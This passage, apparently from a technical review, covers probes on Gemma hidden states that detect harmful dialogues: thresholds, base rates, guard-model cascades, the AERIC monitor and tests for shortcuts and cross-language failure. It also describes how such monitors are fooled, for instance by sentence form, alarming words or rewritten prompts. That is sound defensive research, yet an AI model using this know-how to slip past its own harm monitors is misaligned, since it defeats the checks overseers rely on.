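The loss is −ln(s) for a harmful example with score s and −ln(1 − s) for a harmless one. A harmful dialogue that scores 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one that scores 0.1 adds 2.30. A penalty on the squared weights is added to the loss, and a smaller C gives this penalty more influence. A stronger penalty helps when each vector has 2,560 numbers but the training dialogues cover only a few hundred goals.

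1. Standardise the vectors using the training data.
2. Fit the classifier with C from 0.00001 to 10, multiplying by ten each time, and compare the results on folds that keep each goal together.
3. Refit with the best C on all the training dialogues.
4. Choose the threshold on dialogues from a source that supplied no training data.
5. Run the test set once, with C and the threshold fixed.

The range of C values tested has to extend low enough to include the best one. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *NYUAD at ArGuard Shared Tasks*, fitted logistic regressions to vectors from fine-tuned Gemma models, trying seven values of C from 0.001 to 1,000. On hateful Arabic memes, accuracy with Gemma 3 4B vectors fell from 79% at C = 0.001 to 68% at C = 1. The best value was the smallest they tried, so an even smaller one might have done better. On Arabic text prompts, the choice of C changed accuracy by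 only a point or two for classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, and by three or four points for sorting them into seven harm categories.

More flexible classifiers have a mixed record on single prompts, and the following two results don't justify starting with trees. On the seven-category task, the best random forest on mean-pooled Gemma 4 vectors reached 79% accuracy, compared with 85% for logistic regression. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) compared seven classifiers on vectors from a small text-embedding model. Boosted decision trees had an F1 of 0.955, logistic regression 0.942 and a random forest 0.941.

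A small neural network is the next classifier to try if the validation data justify it. Kramár and colleagues trained the two-layer network in their attention probes for 1,000 steps on the full dataset, using the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.003. On Gemma 3 4B, a network of the same width would have about 266,000 weights, roughly a hundred times as many as a linear probe.

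A network's results also depend on its random starting point, or seed, whereas logistic regression has a single best solution that any converged solver will find. When Kramár and colleagues kept the best of 100 seeds, their weighted test error was 0.8 percentage points lower on average than with the median seed, but slightly higher for one of the ten designs. The choice of design mattered more, with a gap of 3.9 points between the best design and the mean-pooled linear probe. Five to ten seeds should be enough to show how much a network's results vary, and the network is worth keeping only if its median seed beats logistic regression by more than that variation.

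A first probe doesn't need a large dataset. On single prompts, Llorente-Saguer found that a mean-difference direction stopped improving at about 50 examples per class, while a direction optimised to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones was still improving at 100. Multi-turn harm is more varied, so a pilot needs at least this many examples.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose one dialogue in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 70% of harmful dialogues and flags 1% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 dialogues, 100 are harmful and 99,900 are harmless. The classifier correctly flags 70 and wrongly flags 999, so only 70 of its 1,069 flags are correct, or about 6.5%. In general:

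share of flags that are correct = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of dialogues that are harmful (the base rate), D is the share of harmful dialogues caught and F is the false positive rate.

| Harmful dialogues caught | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1% | 70 | 999 | 6.5% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 999 | 9.1% |
| 70% | 0.1% | 70 | 100 | 41% |
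| 50% | 0.1% | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| 70% | 0.01% | 70 | 10 | 88% |

In the first row, catching every harmful dialogue would barely raise the share of flags that are correct, while cutting false positives to a tenth would raise it about sixfold. Having only 6.5% of flags correct may be acceptable if a flag just triggers a second automated check, but it would be indefensible if a flag closed the user's account.

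The base rate also changes what a score means. A probe trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless dialogues gives scores that suit a 50% base rate. If only one in 1,000 dialogues is harmful in use, the operator can adjust the scores by subtracting ln(999), or about 6.9, from the logit. A score of 0.99 then becomes about 0.09. This assumes the original scores were accurate as probabilities and that each class looks the same in training and in use. The correction does not change the ranking of dialogues, so it does not make the classifier better at telling harmful dialogues from harmless ones.

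Measuring a very low false positive rate requires many harmless dialogues. If a classifier flags none of n independent harmless dialogues, the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is about 3/n. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 harmless dialogues with none flagged.

### Near-equal AUROC, very different detection

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but an operator who can tolerate 1% false positives uses only the highest ones. Two detectors tested on 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful dialogues can both have an AUROC of 0.98 and perform very differently at that rate. If the first scores 20 harmless dialogues above every harmful one and ranks everything else correctly, it catches no harmful dialogues at a 1% false positive rate. If the second's only mistake is to score 20 harmful dialogues below every harmless one, it catches 98% of the harmful dialogues at the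 same rate.

Real detectors show the same pattern, but with smaller differences. Llorente-Saguer tested probes and guard models on 670 harmful and 750 harmless single prompts in English. The guard models included ShieldGemma, which is built on Gemma, and Meta's Llama Guard 3.

| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference direction, average of 12 models | 0.975 | 70.6% |
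| Direction optimised for ranking, average of 12 models | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Optimised direction, Gemma 3 1B, last token, raw prompt | 0.974 | 71.7% |
| Optimised direction, Gemma 3 1B, last token, chat template | 0.994 | 91.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.939 | 30.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.998 | 99.6% |

The first two rows differ by 0.007 in AUROC and by 9 percentage points in detection. On the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, adding the chat template raised AUROC by only 0.02 but detection by 20 points. The detection figures are less certain, because 1% of 750 harmless prompts is only seven or eight prompts, and a few unusual ones can move the threshold.

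A probe can fail in the same way when the operator changes the model it reads. When Llorente-Saguer fitted a mean-difference direction on the base version of Gemma 3 1B and applied it to the instruction-tuned version, AUROC was still 0.922, but detection at a 1% false positive rate was 17.5%. A direction fitted on the instruction-tuned version caught 75.1%. The other three model families lost at most 7 points in the same test. Anyone who updates or fine-tunes Gemma should refit the probe and reset its threshold.

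### Choosing the threshold with weighted errors

The simplest rule is to fix the false positive rate. With 3,000 harmless validation dialogues and a limit of 1%, the operator sorts the dialogues' scores and places the threshold just below the 30th highest. This works when there is one kind of harmless traffic, but when there are several, some false positives may matter more than others.

Kramár and colleagues handle this by choosing the threshold that minimises a weighted average of the error rates on their validation datasets:

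weighted error = (w₁e₁ + … + w_ke_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k)

Each e is the error rate on one dataset. The weight is 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on hard negatives. Their validation data contain only short ordinary prompts and short attacks, so just two of the weights affect the choice:

| Possible threshold | Ordinary prompts flagged | Attacks missed | Weighted error |
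|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 5% | 2.27% |
| Middle | 1% | 10% | 1.82% |
| High | 0.5% | 20% | 2.27% |

The rule picks the middle threshold in this invented example. One percentage point of false positives counts as much as ten points of missed attacks.

An operator can derive such weights from costs. The expected cost per dialogue is (1 − π) × F × (cost of a false alarm) + π × (1 − D) × (cost of a miss). At a base rate of one in 1,000, weighting false positives ten times as heavily as misses means treating one missed attack as about as bad as 100 false alarms. If that ratio seems wrong for a particular service, the operator should change the weights.

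The weights strongly affect the selected probe's error rates. In an earlier version of the study, Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many. With the lower weight, the selected probe flagged 1.64% of multi-turn hard negatives instead of 11.48%, but missed 39.38% of multi-turn attacks instead of 26.25%. The reported test totals appear to use different weights from the stated ones. For Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted classifier, the published error rates give a total of 3.1% with the stated weights. The reported total is 2.04%, which matches a weight of 2 for missed attacks. The separate error rates are therefore safer to rely on than the totals.

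Their choice of validation data is worth copying. Ordinary training prompts came from one Google product, while validation and test prompts came from another, with non-coding prompts used for validation and coding prompts for testing. A threshold chosen on the training distribution would probably have been too optimistic, since a probe tends to be most confident on familiar text. A multi-turn classifier's validation set also needs whole dialogues from an unfamiliar source, including hard negatives.

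### Sending uncertain cases to a larger model

A cascade reduces errors by running a second classifier, which needs more compute, on inputs where the first classifier's scores are uncertain. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. The system accepts inputs that score at or below the lower threshold and flags those that score at or above the upper one. A prompted Gemini model classifies the inputs in between.

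When harm is rare, a guard model can recheck every dialogue a probe flags while processing only a small share of the traffic. Suppose 100 of 100,000 dialogues are harmful, and a probe with a low threshold flags 90% of the harmful dialogues and 5% of the harmless ones. The guard model then processes 5,085 dialogues, about 5% of the total. If it flags 90% of the harmful dialogues it receives and 2% of the harmless ones, it produces 81 correct flags and 100 false alarms, so about 45% of the final flags are correct. The real result would probably be worse, because the guard model may wrongly flag the same harmless dialogues as the probe, such as a novelist's questions about poison.

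To find good thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with the large model deciding every case. They then hand cases to the probe from both ends of its score range, always taking the group that adds the least error for each call to the large model avoided. The two ends don't affect each other, so the search is quick. Handing over cases sometimes lowers the error, because the probe is right where the large model is wrong.

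Their cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the inference cost. The probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model. They give the share of inputs sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. Most of the 95% confidence intervals overlap, and Kramár and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the order of the methods. The probe's interval measures how much the result would vary with a different set of 100 seeds, while Flash's measures the uncertainty from a limited number of test examples. The cascade's interval combines the two, so it omits the test-set uncertainty in the probe's decisions. Kramár and colleagues also plotted the cost curve on test data, so its lowest point may be slightly optimistic. The result is a single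 total over nine test sets, so it doesn't show how much the cascade helps on multi-turn dialogues.

Using Gemma's hidden states also saves less compute if Gemma only processes another model's dialogues, because running a guard model of similar size would then take about as much compute as running Gemma.

### AERIC: three linear heads on Gemma 4

*AERIC* tests a small monitor directly against guard models, on both the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3-8B. The monitor scores the assistant's reply token by token, using hidden states from the eighth layer from the end. A fixed projection first reduces each hidden state to 128 numbers, which the method then standardises. Three linear classifiers, or heads, score the result:

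- The hazard head predicts whether harmful text will begin within the next 16 tokens. Its training labels come from FineHarm, which marks where harm starts.
- The support head recognises safe, supportive or calming replies. Its score counts against an alarm, so that an emotional but appropriate reply is less likely to trigger one.
- The residual head scores how far the hidden state has moved from a summary of the prompt, p. It learns from safe and unsafe replies to the same prompts.

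The residual head trains on pairs, with the loss

max(0, 1 − r(unsafe) + r(safe))

The loss is zero once the unsafe reply scores at least 1 higher than the safe one. If the unsafe reply scores 0.8 and the safe one 0.3, the loss is 0.5. The three scores are then combined and smoothed:

g = hazard − α × support + β × residual

mₜ = 0.3gₜ + 0.7mₜ₋₁

Each of the monitor's three heads has 128 weights and a constant, giving 3 × 129 = 387 trained parameters. This total excludes the projection and scaling values, which add about a million stored numbers on Gemma (3.8 MiB). The training data was 1,024 FineHarm examples, 2,048 safe and unsafe replies from Anthropic's HH dataset, and some harmless advice.

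The main comparison used two datasets of single exchanges, not full dialogues. DiaSafety has 1,094 test examples in which the safety of a reply often depends on the message it answers. Harmful Advice has 550 examples of advice that may sound reasonable but be unsafe. The table gives AUROC with 95% confidence intervals.

| Classifier | DiaSafety | Harmful Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor on Gemma 4 E4B | 0.718 (0.688–0.747) | 0.829 (0.786–0.869) |
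| Monitor on Qwen3-8B | 0.714 (0.684–0.743) | 0.858 (0.822–0.893) |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 0.683 (0.651–0.713) | 0.822 (0.783–0.858) |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.686 (0.659–0.712) | 0.678 (0.657–0.701) |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.490 (0.456–0.524) | 0.371 (0.317–0.426) |

On Gemma, the monitor's AUROC is higher than that of Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard model that checks replies as they are written, by 0.035 on DiaSafety and 0.007 on Harmful Advice. The intervals overlap in both cases, but the differences could still be real because every classifier scored the same examples. Resampling the examples and recomputing the difference each time would be a better test. No classifier in the table handles DiaSafety well, since an AUROC of 0.72 is modest.

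The comparison favours the monitor in some ways. WildGuard gave only yes-or-no answers, which usually produce a lower AUROC than the continuous scores behind them. The monitor had also seen harmless advice during training. On Qwen, the hazard head alone reached an AUROC of 0.687 on Harmful Advice, about the same as WildGuard, and adding the support head raised it to 0.843. Much of the monitor's advantage on that dataset may therefore come from learning what ordinary advice looks like, which a developer could also teach a guard model.

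Another weakness is that the smoothing gives the last ten tokens 97% of the weight in the final value of m, the score used to calculate the AUROC figures. If a long reply gives dangerous advice and then ends politely, that score may have fallen again by the end. This matters less in live use, because the monitor can raise an alarm at any token.

### How early the monitor fires

A second experiment measured how often each classifier raised an alarm within the first 64 tokens of a reply to a harmful single-turn prompt. The language model was instructed to answer without refusing. The monitor's threshold was set so that it raised alarms on at most 10% of safe replies in a held-out part of its source data.

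| Classifier, with replies from Gemma 4 E4B | HarmBench (320 prompts) | SocialHarmBench (584 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 46.6% | 73.6% |
| WildGuard, every 8 tokens | 37.5% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 32.8% | 29.6% |
| ShieldGemma, every 8 tokens | 20.9% | 12.0% |

These rates are not comparable as measures of accuracy. The guard models used their own default decisions, which may produce far fewer false alarms than the monitor's 10%, and neither test set contains harmless prompts. If one case in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 46.6% of harmful cases and flags 10% of harmless ones, about 0.5% of the cases it flags will be harmful.

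Much of the monitor's early warning may also come from the prompt. On SocialHarmBench, it had already flagged 67.6% of replies by the eighth token, when few replies could have contained anything harmful. Running the monitor on the last token of the prompt would show how much the reply adds.

### Why ShieldGemma scored below chance

ShieldGemma scores text against a written policy. *AERIC* ran it with four policies: dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit information. It took the highest of the four probabilities as the final score. None of these policies specifically covers poor advice. For example, a reply that tells someone to stop taking a prescribed medicine contains no hatred, harassment or sexual content, and whether it counts as dangerous content depends on the policy's wording.

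A mismatch like this is enough to explain the DiaSafety result. The confidence interval for the AUROC includes 0.5, so ShieldGemma's scores carried little or no information about those labels. On Harmful Advice, however, the whole interval is below 0.5, which means that ShieldGemma usually gave harmless replies higher risk scores than harmful ones. A policy that merely missed the harm would give an AUROC near 0.5. One possible explanation is that the harmless replies mention dangers such as overdose or suicide in warnings, while the harmful ones are vague and cheerful. An error in reading out the scores could also reverse the order. We cannot tell from the reported results which explanation is correct.

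ShieldGemma did much better on Llorente-Saguer's explicit harmful requests, with an AUROC of 0.939, so the *AERIC* result is weak evidence about its general quality. That result shows how poorly a guard model can perform when its policy doesn't match the labels. Before concluding that a probe beats a guard model, a practitioner should write a policy that describes the labelled harm, run the guard model with that policy, and read some of the harmless examples the model scores highest.

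Harmful Advice also seems to contain far more harmful examples than harmless ones, even though *AERIC* calls it balanced. A random ranking's area under the precision-recall curve is about equal to the share of examples that are harmful. ShieldGemma's area was 0.768 even though it ranked the examples worse than randomly, so probably more than three quarters of them are harmful. The small number of harmless examples helps to explain the wide intervals.

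### What monitoring costs in time

*AERIC* measured latency on Qwen3-8B, using 63 harmful prompts and replies of up to 64 tokens on one NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada graphics card. Without monitoring, generating a reply took 1,163 milliseconds on average.

| Added classifier | Extra time per reply | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state monitor | 27 ms | 2.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 924 ms | 79% |
| ShieldGemma 9B, every 8 tokens | 1,863 ms | 159% |
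| WildGuard 7B, every 8 tokens | 2,522 ms | 217% |

The last two figures cover up to eight runs of each guard model, which reread the prompt and the growing reply each time. A single check of the finished reply would take roughly an eighth as long, or about 230 milliseconds for ShieldGemma, but it could not stop the reply partway through. *AERIC* gives no latency for Gemma. The monitor does very little computation per token on either model, so its overhead on Gemma should be similarly small.

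### Gemma vectors and text embeddings

AlDahoul and Zaki compared Gemma vectors with text embeddings by fitting a logistic regression to each. They used 16,831 Arabic prompts for training and 2,405 for development. All were single prompts, and about 80% were labelled unsafe. The table gives the best result for each kind of vector.

| Vectors | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 96% | 0.93 |
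| Fine-tuned Gemma 4 E2B, last token | 95% | 0.92 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma 4 E2B, mean of tokens | 94% | 0.91 |
| Arabic text-embedding model | 94% | 0.90 |

The commercial embedding scored one point higher than Gemma's last token, a difference of about 24 prompts, but the classifier using it still flagged 12% of the safe prompts. AlDahoul and Zaki also chose C on these prompts, so all four results are slightly optimistic. They had fine-tuned Gemma on the task, whereas a probe normally uses vectors from a frozen model, so the comparison doesn't show how well frozen Gemma vectors would have done. They might well have done worse.

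Performance fell sharply on the final blind test, where half the prompts were safe. AlDahoul and Zaki attribute the drop to the new class balance, which can't fully explain it. On the development data, the OpenAI classifier correctly identified 88% of safe prompts and 97% of unsafe ones, which would give 92.5% accuracy on a balanced set. AlDahoul and Zaki replaced it with a rule that flags a prompt if it is close enough to its five nearest unsafe training examples, but even that reached only 84.7%. The prompts had probably changed too. Accuracy on the seven harm categories also fell, from 86% to 74%.

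Text embeddings can be fast to compute. Ahmed and colleagues used BGE-small, a model with 33 million parameters that turns each prompt into 384 numbers. Embedding a prompt took 35 milliseconds on a modest Tesla T4 graphics card, and classifying it with logistic regression brought the total to 38 milliseconds. With other overheads included, requests took 53 milliseconds on average, but the slowest 1% took more than 300.

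Their logistic regression caught 94.7% of harmful prompts with an AUROC of 0.984, but it flagged 5.4% of harmless ones. If one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. The AUROC is weak evidence that the embeddings capture harm, because every harmless prompt came from AlpacaEval and every harmful prompt came from other collections.

### When to use something other than a probe

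A guard model is the better choice for an operator who has a written policy but few labelled dialogues, or whose policy changes often. Changing the policy in a guard model's instructions takes minutes, while a probe needs new labels. Guard models can also be more accurate. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard beat the optimised probe in Llorente-Saguer's test. The extra computation guard models need matters less when traffic is low or when they process only the cases that a probe passes to them. If Gemma is not the assistant, a guard model of similar size should be compared directly with the probe.

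A text embedding suits an operator whose assistant is a closed model, who doesn't want to refit a probe each time they switch assistants, or who cannot run a model of several billion parameters. The hierarchical detector built on E5 shows that embeddings can work on long dialogues if a trained model combines the turns.

A probe is most attractive when Gemma is the assistant, the operator has labelled dialogues like those in real use, and the check has to run during the conversation. Even then, a fair comparison would test every candidate on the same dialogues, match the guard model's policy to the labels, and set each threshold to give the same false positive rate on the same harmless validation set. None of the comparisons here met all these conditions on full multi-turn dialogues with Gemma.

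## Checking for shortcuts and for failure on new data

A probe can beat a guard model on a test set and still fail in use, because it may have learned a shortcut. A shortcut is a feature that separates harmful from harmless dialogues but has nothing to do with harm, such as the phrasing of one attack dataset. If the test set comes from the same sources as the training data, the shortcut works there too. To find it, a reviewer has to change one property of the test dialogues at a time and check whether the scores change as they should.

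### The tests to ask for

| Test | How to run it | Result that reveals a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out a source | Train without one dataset or attack program, then test on it | AUROC is much lower than on familiar sources |
| Hold out a topic | Train without any fraud dialogues, harmful or harmless, then test on both kinds | The probe flags both kinds, or neither |
| Match length | Give both classes the same number of turns and similar token counts | AUROC falls sharply |
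| Rewrite the harm | Swap harmful content for harmless content and keep the sentence form | The probe still flags the dialogue |
| Remove the history | Keep only the last turn, in dialogues where that turn looks harmless alone | The score stays high |
| Shuffle the history | Reorder the exchanges | A probe meant to detect escalation gives the same scores |
| Score the request alone | Run the probe before the reply starts | A score meant for the reply gains nothing from the reply |
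| Change the language | Translate the test dialogues | AUROC falls, or false positives rise |
| Change the model | Rerun a fixed test set after any change to Gemma | The scores shift |

Each test should report both AUROC and the error rates at the original threshold, because one can get worse while the other doesn't. If AUROC stays the same and false positives rise, a new threshold is enough. If AUROC falls, the probe needs different training data or a different design. Error rates at a fixed threshold can change a lot on new data. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* describes a threshold for single prompts that blocked 1% of a general collection of instructions but 26% of the harmless prompts in a safety benchmark.

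### Holding out sources and topics

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) fitted logistic regressions to last-token hidden states from about 105,000 single prompts in 18 datasets. On Gemma 3 27B, the AUROC was 0.999 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.920 when each dataset was held out in turn. The probe therefore misranked about 1 in 1,000 pairs of positive and negative prompts when its training data included other prompts from the test datasets, and about 80 in 1,000 when it did not. The same change lowered AUROC from 0.996 to 0.912 on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.998 to 0.845 and 0.829 on two small Qwen models.

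The make-up of the data is one likely reason. Fomin merged two related datasets, and 11 of the resulting 17 contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a probe can predict the label in those 11 by recognising the dataset. A classifier trained to identify the dataset from Llama's hidden states was right 89% of the time. A practitioner can run the same check on dialogues by training a classifier to tell the harmless sources apart. If it succeeds, each source should supply both harmful and harmless dialogues wherever possible.

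Fomin also looked for shortcuts among sparse-autoencoder features. He trained the probe with each dataset left out in turn, divided each feature's weight by its weight in the full probe, and kept the feature's lowest ratio. A feature whose weight drops from 0.8 to 0.1 has a ratio of 0.125. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 44% had ratios below 0.5 on Gemma, compared with 28% on Llama. The 0.5 cut-off is arbitrary, and other reasonable cut-offs give shares from 14% to 56% on Llama.

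Removing all 14 shortcuts did not fix the probe on Llama. AUROC changed by only 0.1 points, because other features could take their place. Seven remedies, including reweighting the examples and removing the directions that identify datasets, changed performance on held-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

One result goes against the earlier preference for raw hidden states. On held-out datasets, a probe on sparse-autoencoder features from Gemma 3 27B had an accuracy of 76.2%, compared with 68.3% for a probe on raw hidden states. On Llama, the raw probe did better, with 81.8% compared with 74.5%. These accuracies depend on the threshold, so they may not reflect a difference in how well the probes rank examples, but anyone whose Gemma probe fails on a new source has a reason to try both types.

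For dialogues, the natural unit to hold out is an attack program, since Husieva and Alvarez found uneven transfer between programs. Holding out a topic is a separate test, because several programs may involve the same kinds of fraud. The topic test matters more for dialogues than for single prompts, because a subject mentioned in turn 1 stays in Gemma's context and may trigger a flag at every later turn.

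### Rewriting harmful prompts as harmless ones

When a probe fails on a new source, the reviewer still doesn't know what the probe learned instead of harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *False Sense of Security*, using single English prompts on Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. They trained support vector machines on the last token's hidden state at the last layer. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca and the harmful ones from a single dataset, with at most 500 from each. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on Gemma.

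| Model and harmful training data | Same datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.6% | 29.5% | 34.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B, ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8% | 90.6% | 7.5% | 11.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B, BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 79.2% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The last two columns give the share of harmful prompts caught at the default threshold, and Wang and colleagues report no AUROC for them. But a badly placed threshold is unlikely to be the whole problem, because in the third row the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts (20.8%) than of the harmful HarmBench prompts (16.5%).

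Grammar is a plausible explanation. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, whereas most Alpaca prompts are commands, so a probe can separate the two by sentence form. AdvBench's harmful prompts are also commands, so such a probe would classify them as harmless.

A second experiment tested directly whether the probe relied on sentence form. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. On Gemma 3 4B, with Alpaca as the harmless training data, the probe was 99.0% accurate on the original AdvBench data but 24.4% accurate on the rewritten prompts, wrongly flagging about three quarters of them as harmful. On JailbreakBench, it flagged 92% of the rewritten prompts.

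GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewritten prompts, changing their form but keeping their harmless content. Accuracy rose to 82.7% on AdvBench and 90.5% on HarmBench. The probes also reacted to alarming words, flagging 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which include questions such as how to kill a Python process. A word-count classifier was often nearly as accurate as the probes on familiar data, usually exceeding 95%.

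Changing the probe helped little. On Gemma 3 4B, probes trained on BeaverTailsEval caught 24.0% of AdvBench prompts at the first layer, 38.4% at the middle layer and 34.2% at the last. A probe on the base model's last layer caught 33.1%. Logistic regression and a small neural network also failed on the rewritten prompts, with accuracies of roughly 23% to 30%.

These experiments show that a probe trained on such data learns form and vocabulary, but Gemma's hidden states may still contain information about harm. The training data had no harmless prompts phrased like attacks, so using the shortcut didn't hurt the probes' performance in training. When Wang and colleagues asked Gemma 3 4B in words whether prompts were safe, it answered correctly for 98.5% of HarmBench and 99.9% of Alpaca. The Gemma 2 9B probe from Zhang and colleagues, which had different training data and read the assistant header,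 flagged very few of the XSTest prompts. A useful follow-up would add hard negatives to the training data and paraphrase harmful prompts to check that the probe still detects them.

In a dialogue, the rewrite has to cover every turn, including the assistant's replies, or harmful text will remain in Gemma's context. In the banking example, the user would ask in turn 3 for a script that helps his grandmother prove who she is, and the later turns would change to match. If the probe still flags turn 3, it is probably reacting to the bank, the relative and the script rather than to harm. Dialogues built from fixed templates, like those Majhi and colleagues used, make such shortcuts especially easy to learn.

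### Matching lengths and changing the history

Other features can encode a dialogue's length, so Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results with and without length matching and using the difference to judge how much length contributed. For a Gemma probe, the reviewer can pair each harmful dialogue with a harmless one that has the same number of turns and a similar number of tokens. Cutting the harmful dialogues to a common length is riskier because it may remove the harmful content.

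Removing the history tests whether the probe uses earlier turns, but this test is informative only when the last turn looks harmless on its own. If someone writes an openly harmful request in turn 6, a good probe should flag it with or without the first five turns.

A stricter test keeps the last turn fixed and changes what comes before it. For example, "make it shorter" can follow either a fraudulent phone script or a bakery advertisement. A probe that reads only the current turn gives both the same score, so its AUROC on such pairs is exactly 0.5. The advertisement differs from the fraudulent script in topic as well as harm, so the test also needs a harmless phone script from the same setting.

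Results from shuffling need more careful interpretation, because harm often doesn't depend on order. In the earlier example of a user tracking a former partner, the details about the gym, the street and the booking reveal the same plan in any order. The final score should stay high after shuffling and fall when an essential detail is missing. Order does matter for a detector meant to recognise escalation. If it gives shuffled attacks the same scores, it is probably detecting their content instead.

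This test could follow the shuffling method in *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (2026), although that paper is about training chat models rather than detecting harm. Its shuffles range from swapping neighbouring question-answer pairs to reordering larger blocks. Consistency fell mainly in the 20% of dialogues whose later turns depended most on earlier ones, so averaging over all dialogues could hide the effect. The shuffling should keep each question with its answer. The harmless dialogues should be shuffled in the same way, since a probe may react to incoherent text whatever its content.

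### When the request gives away the label of the reply

A probe meant to detect harm in the assistant's reply can score well by detecting dangerous requests from the user instead. Requests for dangerous information get harmful replies more often than requests for recipes do, so the request alone predicts the label.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, measured this on single exchanges, using two sentence-embedding models and averaged hidden states from Qwen2.5 0.5B and 3B. The classifiers compared each text with the average safe and unsafe example. Given only the prompt, they predicted whether the reply was safe with these AUROCs:

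| Dataset | All exchanges | Same prompts in both classes |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.679–0.731 | 0.522–0.548 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.741–0.831 | 0.500 |

The second column uses only prompts that received both a safe and an unsafe reply. In PKU-SafeRLHF, each safe reply has an unsafe partner with the same prompt, so the prompt can't help tell them apart and the result must be 0.5. Keeping test prompts out of the training set doesn't solve the problem, because new prompts about the same dangerous subjects still predict harmful replies.

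The replies did contain useful information. On the matched data, logistic regression on the reply alone scored 0.632 to 0.695 on BeaverTails and 0.733 to 0.843 on PKU-SafeRLHF. But simple features such as length, punctuation and refusal phrases scored 0.561 and 0.640 respectively, so style may also explain part of this result.

The problem is probably worse for a Gemma probe on full dialogues. Kadadekar's encoders read only the reply for the main results, but Gemma's hidden states during a reply can also reflect the request and every earlier turn, so a topic introduced in turn 1 may predict a harmful reply in turn 8. To control for this, a developer can stop a dialogue after a user turn, generate several replies from that point, label them, and keep the set only if it includes both harmful and harmless replies. The probe's score at the end of the user's turn is then the baseline that its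 score on the reply should beat.

Kadadekar also tested a score that needs no harmful examples, which measures similarity to the average safe reply. It performed close to chance on the two human-labelled datasets, with AUROCs of 0.457 to 0.545. Using the difference between the average safe reply and the average harmful one raised the AUROCs to 0.588 to 0.738. The first score fails because the harmful average can lie further in the same direction as the safe average. For example, if safe replies average (0.6, 0) and harmful ones average (0.8, 0), the harmful ones get the higher safety score. A developer who has only safe dialogues therefore cannot rely on this score to find harmful ones.

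### Text in other languages

A probe trained on English may fail in another language because the model represents harm along different directions in that language, or because the change of language moves every score past the threshold.

In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) examined the first possibility in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They translated single English prompts into seven other languages and found the sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted a harmful reply, a harmless reply or the language of the prompt. In the late layers of Llama and Qwen, the harm features partly shared directions with the language features, with average cosine similarities of 0.30 and 0.34. In Gemma, the harm and language features were largely separate. For six of the eight languages, no feature was in both groups, and the similarities were only 0.08 to 0.13.

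That separation is encouraging for a Gemma probe, but English was also an exception in the model's late layers, where its features for harmful and harmless replies had similarities of at most 0.10 with those of any other language. Features were more alike across languages in the middle layers, where the German and Chinese features for harmless replies reached a similarity of 0.62. A late-layer probe trained on English might therefore rely on directions that Gemma hardly uses for other languages. This is an inference, because Upadhyaya and Sikdar compared only the top five features of each kind and did not test whether a probe transfers between languages.

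The model card *LLM Guardrails Probing* trained logistic regressions on English examples from Aegis 2.0, a dataset of prompts and single replies, then evaluated them on English and Russian test sets. PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a classifier ranks examples, without setting a threshold.

| Model | Layer | PR-AUC, English | PR-AUC, Russian | Macro-F1, English | Macro-F1, Russian |
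|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B base | 14 | 0.932 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.460 |
| Gemma 3 4B, listed as instruct | 16 | 0.928 | 0.898 | 0.794 | 0.702 |
| Gemma 3 4B base | 34 | 0.935 | 0.715 | 0.810 | 0.398 |
| Qwen3 4B base | 26 | 0.930 | 0.851 | 0.796 | 0.441 |
| Qwen3 4B base | 36 | 0.920 | 0.746 | 0.797 | 0.403 |

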